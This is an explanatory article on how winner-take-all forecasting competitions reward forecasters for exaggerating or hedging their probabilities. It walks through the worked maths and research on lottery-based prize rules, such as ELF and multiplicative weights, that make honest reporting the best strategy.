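# Jens Witkowski's forecasting-competition results and how Good Judgment Open and Metaculus reward forecasters

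## Why does a prize for the highest score reward misreporting?

In a forecasting competition, people put probabilities on future events. The organiser scores those probabilities once the outcomes are known and rewards the people with the best scores. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus are public forecasting websites where anyone can take part. Jens Witkowski, an associate professor at the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, studies how to get honest information from a crowd and how to judge it. He was earlier a postdoctoral researcher in the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, according to the Frankfurt School's page *Jens Witkowski*. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed that a single prize can lead people to submit probabilities they do not believe, and designed lotteries that remove this incentive.

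Forecasting competitions normally give prizes to the highest scorers. The Good Judgment Project gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid their travel to a conference, and Netflix offered $1,000,000 to the team that best predicted how its users would rate films. Witkowski and colleagues say organisers do this because a big prize attracts more attention than many small payments, and paying one person is less trouble than paying everyone. But organisers took their scoring formulas from a setting where everyone is paid, and the formulas create different incentives when only the winner is paid.

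### Paying everyone, and paying only the winner

A forecaster's belief is the probability she holds, and her report is the probability she submits. The quadratic score of a report r is 1 − (r − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is just (r − y)², so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. The quadratic and log scores are both proper scoring rules, which means that her expected score, calculated from her own belief, is highest when her report equals that belief.

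For the quadratic score this takes one line of algebra. With belief p and report r, the expected score is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 expects a score of 0.84 if she reports it honestly and 0.83 if she reports 0.9. If she is paid a dollar per point, exaggerating costs her a cent on average.

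Under the highest-score-wins rule, which the research papers call Simple Max, the organiser adds up each forecaster's scores and gives one prize to the highest total. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with one event and two forecasters, who believe its probability is 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has probability 0.2. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has probability 0.8.

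| Her report (belief 0.8) | Expected quadratic score | Expected log score | Chance of beating a rival who reports 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.830 | −0.526 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 0.840 | −0.500 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.830 | −0.545 | 50% (a tie, settled by a coin) |
| 0.91 | 0.828 | −0.557 | 80% |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | minus infinity | 80% |

She gives up about a hundredth of a point and quadruples her chance of the prize. Her rival can make the same calculation. If the two know each other's beliefs and a coin toss breaks ties, both have a reason to keep raising their reports until they reach 1. The organiser then learns only that both think the event is more likely than not.

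Adding a third entrant can hurt the best-informed forecaster. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice's quadratic score is 0.75 whether or not the event happens, while Bob and Charlie each have an expected score of 0.59. But Alice never wins, because Bob scores 0.99 if the event happens and Charlie scores 0.99 if it does not. To have any chance of winning, she must report a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, and then she wins half the time.

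### Extremizing in real contests

Earlier work had already shown the general direction of the distortion. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled two forecasters who care partly about their own score and partly about beating the other. Such a forecaster should typically report a probability nearer 0 or 1 than her belief, which is now called extremizing. This makes competent forecasters look overconfident, because events they report at 95% may happen only 80% of the time, just as they believed. A decision maker can still get well-calibrated probabilities by correcting for the exaggeration, but needs some idea of how much each forecaster exaggerates.

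Misreporting is not bad for the organiser in every respect. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and coauthors in which, under one particular model of who knows what, a plain average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a plain average of honest ones. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts, some of which push the average toward 0% or 100%, beat the plain average in practice and can use honest reports. This seems right, since an organiser with honest forecasts can always extremize them afterwards. They also point out that entrants spend time guessing at each other when they could be studying the question, and no later correction recovers that time.

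Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, spent time this way and won the 2017 college basketball contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He finished ahead of more than 440 others, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, from his employer, Battelle. Entrants gave a probability for every possible pairing of teams and could enter twice, and the top five won prizes. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would probably submit, which he trained on entries from 2015. He then simulated the tournament and its leaderboard 10,000 times to find the pair of entries that most often put him in the top five. In the winner's interview, which the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) reproduces, he estimated his chance of a prize at 15% with a straightforward entry and 25% with the optimised pair.

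Those two figures come from his own model, and part of the difference must come from simply having a second entry. Landgraf described searching for whatever would finish high, without deciding beforehand which way to adjust his forecasts, although researchers like to cite the case as an example of extremizing.

Other entrants have been just as open about misreporting. The blogger Scott Alexander ran a contest on the events of 2022 and told entrants on the form that nothing but honest predictions would give them a strategic advantage. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, called this "totally false". Alexander (2023), in *Who Predicted 2022?*, printed Stein-Perlman's explanation: "I don't care about expected score, just probability of doing very well." *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest saying much the same. These anecdotes show that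 good forecasters sometimes misreport on purpose, but not how common this is.

### Do more questions cure it?

The worked examples so far have a single question, but Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honesty need not give the best chance of coming first, however many questions there are. They use the word "folklore" for the hope that luck evens out over a long list of questions, and trace that hope to remarks such as one by the mathematician David Aldous that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". In Aldous (2019), *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, that sentence follows directly from the point that honesty gives the best expected score. It is correct about scores, but the chance of coming first is a separate matter.

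In their counterexample, one forecaster is much better than everybody else. She knows the true probability of every event, say 90% for one of the two answers. Her rivals know nothing and always report 50%, and she knows this. On average she scores 0.91 per question against their 0.75, so she can lose the prize only through a run of bad luck. She can reduce that risk by hedging, which means moving her reports toward those of her rivals. Hedging lowers her average score but also makes her score vary less. The authors compare her to a basketball team that is ahead near the end of a game and runs down the clock.

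It is easy to check this by counting. Suppose she reports r for the answer she favours on every question, and a share c of her favoured answers turn out right. Her average squared gap is c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r². Her rivals' is always 0.25. For any r above 0.5, hers is the smaller when

c > (r + 0.5)/2.

So if she honestly reports 0.9, she wins if she gets more than 70% of the answers right, while if she reports 0.7, she needs only more than 60%. Reporting 0.7 therefore wins whenever reporting 0.9 would, and also when she gets between 60% and 70% right.

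| | Honest report, 0.9 | Hedged report, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers needed out of 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Chance of winning with 9 questions | 94.7% | 99.2% |
| Right answers needed out of 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Chance of winning with 32 questions | 99.92% | 99.9994% |

In this simplified case she should go even further. With nine questions, a report of 0.51 wins whenever she gets at least five right, which happens 99.9% of the time. Her expected score is then barely above that of people who know nothing, but the prize doesn't depend on her margin of victory.

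The theorem also covers rivals who report only roughly what they believe. If everyone's reports stay close to their beliefs, the well-informed forecaster does better by moving to the midpoint between her belief and 50%, so near-honest reporting by everyone cannot be an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone). Monroe and colleagues give the example of a belief of 0.9, a report of 0.7 and 32 or more questions. That is far fewer than the 2,300 or so questions that the theorem's sufficient condition seems to require for a belief of 0.9. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the direct count shows the advantage at nine questions against rivals who report exactly 50%.

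With 32 questions, the honest forecaster loses about one contest in 1,200 and the hedger about one in 180,000. Hedging still improves a forecaster's chance of winning, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so few people seem likely to bother. But the damage does not shrink along with the gain. If she does hedge, every one of her 32 reports is 20 points away from what she believes, and she is the only person in the contest who knows anything.

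The rivals' best reply is to gamble, at least in a very short contest. With one question and one rival, Monroe and colleagues find that the informed forecaster reports certainty and the uninformed one picks 0 or 1 by coin toss. If the informed forecaster's belief is 90%, she wins the prize 70% of the time, down from 90% if both were honest. With two questions, she mixes hedging and extremizing. Nobody has found the equilibrium for longer contests. In numerical experiments, Monroe and colleagues have not found an extremizing strategy that helps the weaker forecaster when the list of questions is very long.

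### Close rivals and large crowds

Two forecasters of similar ability have less reason to misreport in a long contest. A slightly higher score on one question midway through slightly raises a forecaster's chance of finishing ahead, by an amount that depends on how the other questions might turn out. If the gap between the two forecasters on those questions could easily fall either way, over a wide range, then each extra hundredth of a point raises that chance by about the same amount. Maximising the chance of winning is then almost the same as maximising expected score, and honest reporting maximises expected score. For a forecaster who is far ahead or far behind, the chance of winning doesn't rise so steadily with each extra hundredth, so the spread of her score matters to her as well as its average.

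Monroe and colleagues prove this for two contestants, provided that the gap between their scores is uncertain enough and varies smoothly, and that each contestant puts her own chance of winning between roughly 20% and 80%. Under these conditions, each contestant's report on every question stays close to her belief. The bound on the difference shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many questions.

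A long contest tends to destroy the even match. Suppose one of the two contestants scores better by 0.01 per question on average, and the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.3. After 100 independent questions, she is ahead with a probability of about 63%, comfortably within the range. After 10,000, the probability is above 99.9%, and hedging helps her again. So "more questions" is poor advice by itself. The contest needs enough questions for the gap to be uncertain, but few enough that the two remain closely matched.

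Most contests have more than two serious entrants, and the theorem doesn't cover them. A good forecaster has to beat the best of the others, and the best of fifty scores will usually be high even if the fifty people are no better than she is. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that this makes skilled forecasters extremize again, which would fit the stories from Kaggle and Alexander's contest.

*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers contests with a very large number of forecasters and assumes that they all share the same correct belief. For example, suppose 20 forecasters enter a contest on a single event that has a 90% probability. In equilibrium, 18 of them report 1 and two report 0. Each of the 18 has a 0.9/18 chance of winning and each of the two has a 0.1/2 chance, so everyone has a 5% chance and nobody gains by switching sides. Anyone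 who switches to an honest 0.9 never wins, because someone else has always reported the outcome exactly. The share of forecasters who report 1 still reveals the true probability, but luck alone determines who wins.

How widely this applies depends on the number of questions. The strongest version needs at least 2^(m+1) forecasters for m questions, or two for every possible combination of outcomes. The 442 entrants that Frongillo and colleagues count in Kaggle's 2017 contest would be enough for at most seven questions. What happens with medium-sized groups is still an open question.

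Questions are also easy to overcount. Frongillo and colleagues treat the Kaggle contest as equivalent to 2,278 binary events, one for each possible pairing of 68 teams. But a knockout tournament among 68 teams has only 67 games, and the other pairings can't be scored because they are never played. Correlation between questions reduces the effective number further. For instance, many political questions depend on a single election. An honest forecaster would estimate each probability under either winner and average the two, but someone who only wants to come first can pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had already won. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* raises this problem for tests of AI forecasters, where people are likely to keep using the systems with the best scores.

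A visible leaderboard helps forecasters choose how to misreport, because the best distortion depends on whether they are ahead or behind. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes both kinds of distortion in sports prediction. Someone in second or third place with a few games left, who believes the probability is 55%, may well submit 100% and hope. The author also admits to doing the opposite, submitting much more cautious probabilities for the last few games than the calculated ones. The submitted probabilities turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers', which another entrant had been using all along. The paper proposes collecting every forecast before the first game. That removes the running score, but Landgraf's method in 2017 didn't need one, because he worked from a guess at what everyone else would submit.

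## How can one prize be awarded so that honest forecasts are best?

Under the highest-score-wins rule, the forecasts and outcomes determine the winner, and chance only breaks ties. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule, one that doesn't use chance, can make honesty strictly best. Honesty is strictly best if a forecaster always lowers her chance of winning by reporting anything other than her belief. They therefore turned to lotteries in which better forecasts bring better odds.

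The proof is a counting argument. Suppose there is one question and all the rivals report 50%. Once a forecaster has submitted her report, a deterministic rule leaves four possibilities: she wins whatever happens, she never wins, she wins only if the event happens, or she wins only if it doesn't. Among any five different reports, at least two must therefore win in exactly the same circumstances. If she believes one of those two numbers, she can submit the other and have the same chance of winning. More questions add possibilities, 16 with two questions and 2^(2^m) with m, but the number is always finite, and she can choose among infinitely many reports.

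Deterministic rules can still ensure that honesty is never worse than misreporting, though it is sometimes no better. For example, suppose the first of two forecasters wins if her report is on the right side of 50%, and otherwise the second wins, whatever the second reported. Neither can gain by misreporting. But if the first forecaster believes the probability is 0.8, she thinks she has an 80% chance of winning whether she reports 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the organiser learns only which side of 50% her belief is on.

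In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) found another, theoretical way around the theorem. They imagine an organiser who can score forecasts against each event's true probability instead of its outcome, 0 or 1. A true probability can take infinitely many values, so the counting argument no longer applies. They prove that honesty is then an equilibrium under the highest-score-wins rule in some cases, such as when forecasters have no initial leaning and make independent errors that follow a bell curve. This guarantee is weaker, because in an equilibrium honesty need only be best when everyone else is honest. Since no organiser knows the true probabilities, WOMAC replaces them with an average of the forecasts from the most accurate other entrants, but Srinivasan and colleagues do not prove that honesty is best under that substitute.

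### Turning scores into odds

For honest forecasts to be best in a lottery, each forecaster's chance of winning must be a proper score. The chances also can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Dividing each forecaster's quadratic score by everybody's total is an obvious way to set chances of winning that add up to 1, but it lets forecasters gain by misreporting. In an example from the 2018 conference paper by Witkowski and colleagues, two forecasters both believe that the probability of an event is 0.9. If both report it, each wins half the time. If one of them reports 0.8, her chance of winning is 0.96/1.95 when the event happens and 0.36/0.55 when it doesn't, which by her own belief averages 50.9%. Because the total is much lower when the event doesn't happen, an extra hundredth of a point improves her chance about five times as much in that unlikely case, so she gains by shifting her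 report toward it.

The distortion can also go the other way. Against a rival who is sure to report 100%, a forecaster who believes 50% wins 71% of the time if she is honest and 74% if she reports 80%. When the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and she wins no matter what she reported, so her report matters only if it does.

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, had already dealt with a similar problem in betting. Under their rule, each forecaster receives her own score minus the average score of the others. Her report doesn't affect the others' average, so the report that maximises her expected score also maximises her expected payment. The payments add up to zero, so the worse forecasters pay the better ones and no outside money is needed.

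Witkowski and colleagues use the same subtraction to set the odds of a lottery, which they call the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average of the others' scores).

Any proper score that stays between 0 and 1 works, including the quadratic score. Frongillo and colleagues describe this as each forecaster betting a 1/n share of the prize and getting back between 0 and 2/n. Her chance can't be negative, because her score is never more than one point below the average of the others. The chances add up to 1 because each forecaster's score cancels out of the total. A score of S adds S/n to her own chance and subtracts S/(n(n − 1)) from each of the n − 1 others, which leaves n shares of 1/n.

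Take again the two forecasters who believe 0.8 and 0.9, and suppose the second reports 0.9. If the first reports 0.8, she scores 0.96 against 0.99 if the event happens, and 0.36 against 0.19 if it doesn't. Her chance of winning is then 48.5% if it happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Since she believes the event has an 80% probability, her overall chance of winning is 0.8 × 48.5% + 0.2 × 58.5% = 50.5%.

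| Her report (belief 0.8) | ELF: chance if the event happens | ELF: chance if it doesn't | ELF: overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 46.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.80 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.90 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.95 | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |
| 1.00 | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% |

Reporting 0.95 would quadruple her chance of winning under the highest-score-wins rule, but under ELF it lowers her chance by about one percentage point. Honesty is therefore best under ELF, but only by a small margin that shrinks as more people enter. If she believes p and reports r, her chance falls by (r − p)²/n, where n is the number of entrants. With 100 entrants, the same exaggeration would lower her chance by about 0.02 percentage points, which is unlikely to deter anyone who has another reason to exaggerate.

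Skill has just as little effect on the chance of winning. If the true probability is 0.8, the first forecaster still beats her less accurate rival only 50.5% of the time. With n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, even if she is perfect and everyone else is completely wrong. In a field of 100, a perfect forecaster would therefore lose at least 98% of the time.

Duplicate accounts would also be a problem on a public website. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, point out that Kilgour and Gerchak's payments encourage people to enter under several names. ELF also encourages this because every account brings its own starting share. In a contest with 100 entries, a forecaster of average ability who opens a second account raises her chance of winning from 1/100 to 2/101.

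### One lottery per question

With several questions, the simplest extension is to average each forecaster's chances across them, which amounts to picking one question at random and running its lottery. Honesty is still strictly best, even if the questions are related. But a single draw decides the prize, so the extra questions do little to help the best forecaster. In another example from the 2018 paper, every event has a true probability of 50%, and one forecaster always reports 50% while the other always reports 100%. The forecaster who reports 100% wins 37.5% of the time, and adding questions never reduces that.

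The version for independent events, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery on every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. (The 2018 paper and Frongillo and colleagues call this version ELF.) In the same example, the better forecaster wins each lottery with a probability of 62.5%. Her chance of winning most of them is about 78% with nine questions and more than 99% with 101. In general, if the events are independent and the best forecaster keeps a fixed lead in accuracy over everyone else, her chance of winning the prize approaches 1 as the number of questions grows, although the number needed can be very large.

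Honesty is best under I-ELF because winning one more lottery can never hurt a forecaster and may decide the contest in her favor. It is still best if she wants to stop a particular rival, such as someone tied with her, from winning a lottery. Any increase in her own chance comes equally from all her rivals, so the report that maximizes her chance also minimizes that rival's.

This argument applies to each question separately and requires what Witkowski and colleagues call belief independence, which means that learning one question's outcome, or her rivals' reports on it, must not change what a forecaster expects on another question. She may still believe some of her rivals are better forecasters than she is.

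The 2018 paper gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Two forecasters predict many questions that will all have the same answer, which has an 80% probability of being "yes". If both report 0.8 throughout, each wins the contest half the time. If one of them instead reports 1 throughout and the answer is "yes", she wins each question's lottery with a probability of 52%, which over enough questions makes her almost certain to win the contest. Her overall chance of winning therefore approaches 80% as the number of questions grows. With 101 questions it rises only from 50% to about 52.5%, and with 1,001 it reaches about 72%.

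The paper leaves open how badly I-ELF does with the milder correlations that most organisers would face. It shows that a forecaster should still report honestly on any question unrelated to the others. An organiser with closely related questions could use the averaged version of ELF, but skill would then hardly affect who wins. If the questions are all copies of one another, no rule can reliably find the best forecaster, because a hundred copies contain no more information about skill than one.

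Both lotteries are simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. In I-ELF, the organiser can publish outcomes and past forecasts during the contest, but should not draw any lottery until all the forecasts are in. Otherwise a forecaster too far behind to catch up would have no reason to take care over her remaining forecasts. Even so, Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever used the design in a meaningful competition. They think the randomness is one important reason, since organisers still strongly prefer the ordinary rule despite its incentives.

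### How much skill can count

Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for one event and two forecasters, no rule that makes honest forecasts best gives the more accurate forecaster a better chance of winning than ELF does. This holds provided that the rule ignores forecasters' identities, that the odds change smoothly with the reports, and that the more accurate forecaster always has the better odds.

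The proof builds on *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008), which showed that honest betting schemes with a few other reasonable properties must all compare people's scores by subtracting one from another. With two forecasters, the organiser can then choose only the score and its scale. A larger scale would make skill matter more, but ELF's quadratic score already runs from 0 to 1, and any larger scale would give some forecasters a negative chance of winning.

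So if the true probability is 0.8, such a rule can give a forecaster who reports 0.8 at most a 50.5% chance of winning against a rival who reports 0.9. That is still much better than her chance under the highest-score-wins rule, where she would win only 20% of the time if both were honest.

The theorem doesn't cover larger contests, where the 2018 paper suggests the organiser could do better by sometimes withholding the prize. The forecasters' chances of winning would then no longer have to add up to 1, so accuracy could affect them more strongly.

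Which of two forecasters counts as more accurate can depend on the score used. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the two forecasters report 0.9 and 0.51. The report of 0.51 has the better expected quadratic score because it is slightly closer to 0.7. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the reported probability. On this score, the report of 0.9 does better, with an expected score of 0.73 against 0.71. An organiser can build ELF on either score, since both stay between 0 and 1.

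Unlike the quadratic score, the log score has no lower limit. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no honest rule with smooth odds and equal treatment can always favour the forecaster with the better expected log score. For example, if an event has a true probability of 1% and two forecasters report 0% and 5%, the 0% report has an infinitely worse expected log score, because the event could happen. But a chance of winning can't fall below zero, so a lottery can impose only a limited penalty, and only in the 1% of cases where the event happens. With the quadratic score, the expected penalties are 0.0001 for reporting 0% and 0.0016 for reporting 5%, so ELF favours the forecaster who reported 0%. Any other bounded proper score would do the same if the true probability were low enough.

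### Rivals who know something

Kilgour and Gerchak's scheme, the 2008 work by Lambert and colleagues and the 2018 paper all use a definition of honesty that treats rivals' reports as fixed numbers. That suits a bet between people who have agreed to disagree. But most forecasters think other people know things they don't, so they expect their rivals' reports to be higher when the event is going to happen. In the longer version of the 2018 paper, published in *Management Science* in 2023, Witkowski and colleagues require honesty to be best whatever connection a forecaster expects between her rivals' reports and the outcome.

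To see why this matters, suppose we pay a forecaster her quadratic score multiplied by her rival's report. If the rival's report is fixed at 0.6, multiplying by it doesn't change her best report. But if she thinks the rival always knows the answer, she expects the multiplier to be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her score then counts only when the event happens, so she should report 100% however likely she thinks the event is.

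Witkowski and colleagues also work through a less extreme case. Four forecasters start from a probability of 50%, and each receives a private clue. The expert's clue is right 80% of the time and the others' clues 70% of the time. The organiser uses a lottery adapted from the 2008 work, which multiplies the scores of each pair of forecasters by a factor that rises with the other two people's reports. When the expert's clue points to "yes", she believes the event has an 80% chance of happening. But the factor on her score averages 0.6 if the event happens and only 0.448 if it doesn't, so she does best by reporting 84.3%, even though she knows she is the best-informed forecaster in the contest.

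Under ELF she has no such reason, because the formula only subtracts her rivals' scores, and her own report can't change those, however closely the rivals' reports follow the outcome. Lambert and colleagues found in 2014 that a slight bias can arise in a related scheme where people choose how much to bet, because the total amount bet may be correlated with the outcome. In ELF everyone bets the same 1/n, so the total is fixed. Modelling competitors' submissions, as Landgraf did, would not help an entrant under ELF.

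### Rankings and hiring

Many competitions publish a full ranking or give smaller prizes to the runners-up. With I-ELF, the organiser can rank forecasters by the number of lotteries they won. Under belief independence, honesty is still strictly best as long as everyone prefers a higher place to a lower one. With enough independent questions, the ranking also comes to match the true order of accuracy.

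Other organisers want to use a contest to hire someone who will forecast well on later questions, as recruiters use the results of Kaggle contests. Witkowski and colleagues treat the contest's questions as a sample from a larger population and define accuracy as a forecaster's expected score across that population. If everyone reports honestly and there are enough questions, the person with the highest total score is very likely to be nearly as accurate as the best forecaster available. But giving the prize to the highest scorer gives people reasons to report dishonestly. I-ELF offers a similar guarantee about the person it selects and makes honest reporting the best strategy with any number of questions. Both guarantees apply only to later questions that resemble the ones in the contest.

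## How many questions does it take to pick a good forecaster?

Even if everyone reports honestly, the best forecaster may have little chance of winning. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous simulated a contest with 300 honest forecasters and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ran from 5% to 95%. The best forecaster always reported the true probability. Each of the others was off by their own fixed amount, too high or too low at random on each question. These amounts rose evenly from one forecaster to the next, up to 30 percentage points for the worst. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate forecaster, and the very best forecasters never won.

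Skill counts for much more when only two people compete. In the same model, a perfect forecaster beats someone who is off by 10 points 87% of the time. Her chance of finishing first falls as the number of rivals grows. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always reports 0.5 and scores exactly 75 over 100 questions. Someone who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random expects to score 74, but beats her if at least 56 of the 100 errors are toward the outcome, which happens about 14% of the time. If 20 people forecast this way, at least one of them finishes ahead of her about 95% of the time. Adding more perfect forecasters would not make it more likely that one of them wins, because they would all submit the same forecasts and get the same score.

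More questions help. With 400, each of the 20 has only a 2% chance of beating her, but at least one still does about a third of the time.

Aldous points out that the model exaggerates the scatter, because real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, so that even the best forecaster was off by 15 points, better forecasters did win more often than worse ones, though the best still won less often than one might guess. The lucky winners in the first simulation were also quite good. Being off by 10 points on every question worsens the expected score by only 0.01 per question.

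### How the number grows with the crowd

An organiser may be content with a winner who is nearly as good as the best forecaster. In 2021, Frongillo and colleagues asked how many questions it takes to pick one. They define accuracy as 1 minus the average squared gap between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities, and look for a winner whose accuracy is within ε of the best, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Because this definition uses beliefs, forecasters can't raise their accuracy by reporting strategically.

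I-ELF runs a lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. They proved that the number of questions it needs must grow at least as fast as n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. Their example has one perfect forecaster and n − 1 who are completely wrong on every question. Under the highest-score-wins rule, one question would be enough to tell them apart. But under I-ELF, the perfect forecaster has only a 2/n chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has a chance of just under 1/n. With 100 forecasters and 100 questions, she wins two lotteries on average, while the luckiest of the other 99 will usually win at least four.

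Frongillo and colleagues also proved that a number of questions growing as n log n is enough, whereas the earlier proof by Witkowski and colleagues required n² log n. Their proof needs fewer questions because it accounts for how rarely any one person wins a lottery, which limits how much luck can change that person's total.

If all n forecasters were honest, the highest-score-wins rule would need a number of questions that grows only as log n, and no rule can do better. Frongillo and colleagues found a rule that needs questions at the same rate of growth and also keeps forecasters' reports close to their beliefs.

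### Multiplicative weights

The rule comes from machine learning, where multiplicative weights is a standard method for deciding which of several experts to rely on. Each forecaster gets a weight of exp(η × total score), and her chance of winning is her weight divided by the sum of all forecasters' weights. The organiser chooses η. If it is zero, everyone has the same chance, and if it is very large, the highest scorer almost always wins.

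To see why a small η discourages misreporting, consider a forecaster's report on one question, with everything else fixed. If she believes p, her best report is

p / (p + (1 − p)a),

where a is the improvement in her chance from an extra hundredth of a point if the event doesn't happen, divided by the improvement if it does. If the extra hundredth is worth the same in both cases, a is 1 and she should report p. Under the highest-score-wins rule, it may decide the contest in one case and be worthless in the other. Under multiplicative weights, one question changes anyone's total by at most 1, and therefore any weight by a factor of at most e^η. Frongillo and colleagues show that a then lies between e^(−3η) and e^(3η), which keeps her best report within 4η of her belief.

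This is true whatever her rivals report and however the other questions turn out. Any report more than 4η from her belief is therefore dominated, meaning she could improve her chance of winning against any set of rivals by moving it closer to her belief. This makes the rule approximately truthful. Drawing most winners at random would easily give a weaker guarantee, that nobody can gain much by misreporting. But then nobody would lose much by misreporting either, so the organiser couldn't rely on the reports.

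The table shows how many questions are enough for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 (ε) of the best forecaster's. The numbers come from the formulas in the 2021 paper.

| Rule | Sufficient number of questions | 100 forecasters | 10,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-ELF, original bound | 2(n − 1)² ln(4(n − 1)/δ)/ε² | 17.6 million | 272 billion |
| I-ELF, tighter bound | 5(n − 1) ln(4(n − 1)/δ)/ε² | 444,000 | 68 million |
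| Multiplicative weights | 200 ln(2n/δ)/ε² | 166,000 | 258,000 |
| Highest score wins, if all were honest | 2 ln(n/δ)/ε² | 1,520 | 2,440 |

Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour doesn't increase the number of questions needed, because under multiplicative weights that number grows at the same rate as in the honest benchmark. They are right about the growth rate, but for 100 forecasters the figure is still about 110 times the benchmark's. With 37 or fewer forecasters, the tighter I-ELF formula gives a smaller number than the multiplicative-weights formula, even though the I-ELF number grows faster.

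All four formulas are upper bounds with loose constants, so fewer questions may well be enough. Suppose there are two forecasters, one who always reports 1 and one who always reports 0, and the true probability is either 55% on every question or 45% on every question. The last formula gives 738 questions, but about 270 would be enough.

Much of I-ELF's need for more questions is real, however. If the best of 100 forecasters leads each of the others by exactly 0.1 per question, she has a 1.1% chance of winning each lottery, while each of the others has just under 1%. She would need roughly 190,000 questions for a 95% chance of winning the most lotteries. Multiplicative weights, with the η of 0.0025 used in the formula, would need about 30,000 in the same situation.

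A margin of 0.1 is also generous. If the best forecaster is perfect, someone who is off by 31 points on every question is still within it, and so is everybody in Aldous's first simulation. A margin of 0.01 would exclude people who are off by more than 10 points, but it multiplies every number in the table by 100. The honest highest-score-wins rule would then need 152,000 questions. But the formula has to cover forecasters who disagree wildly, and luck can push their scores far apart. If all the true probabilities are 50% and 99 rivals are each off by 10 points, a perfect forecaster needs only about 1,100 questions for a 95% chance of coming first.

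### What a small η costs in a short contest

Few tournaments have even 1,000 questions. In one with 70, a forecaster who outscores a rival by 0.05 per question finishes 3.5 points ahead. Under multiplicative weights, she is exp(3.5η) times as likely to win as the rival.

| η | Her chance compared with the rival's | Furthest a report may stray (4η) | Best report for a belief of 0.8 in a large field that reports 0.5 |
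|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.9% higher | 0.01 | 0.8002 |
| 0.05 | 19% higher | 0.20 | 0.805 |
| 0.2 | twice as high | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With η = 0.0025, the organiser chooses almost at random. With η = 0.05, skill counts for a little more, but the theorem allows someone who believes 0.8 to report anything from 0.6 to 1.

The last column suggests that the theorem is far too pessimistic about this. When a large field reports 0.5 on everything, a forecaster who believes 0.8 does best by exaggerating only slightly, even with η = 0.2. An organiser could therefore probably use a larger η than the theorem seems to permit. Frongillo and colleagues leave open which value would stop people from bothering to strategise. But no sensible η makes up for having only 70 questions. With η = 0.2, a forecaster whose 99 rivals all finish 3.5 points behind her has a 2% chance of winning.

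### Choosing an expert every round

Multiplicative weights was designed for repeated decisions, and Frongillo and colleagues also analyse it in that setting. In each round, every expert submits a forecast, and the algorithm uses one expert's forecast, chosen at random with weights based on past scores. Then everyone sees the outcome. The experts want to be chosen. The algorithm's regret is the total score the best expert would have got by always reporting honestly, minus the algorithm's own expected total.

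Earlier guarantees applied only to experts who don't care about anything beyond the next round. An expert who plans ahead might misreport now to improve her chances much later. Frongillo and colleagues let experts care about being picked in any future rounds, weighted in any way. They prove that, for a suitable η, the regret after T rounds with n experts is at most 2√(10T ln n). With 100 experts, this bound is about 0.14 points per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.014 after a million.

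The proof adds two losses. The first occurs even with honest experts, while the algorithm learns which experts are accurate, and it grows as √T if η shrinks as 1/√T. The second comes from misreporting. A report within 4η of an expert's belief changes a quadratic score by at most twice that distance, so misreporting adds at most 8η per round. Over T rounds, that is at most a multiple of √T as well.

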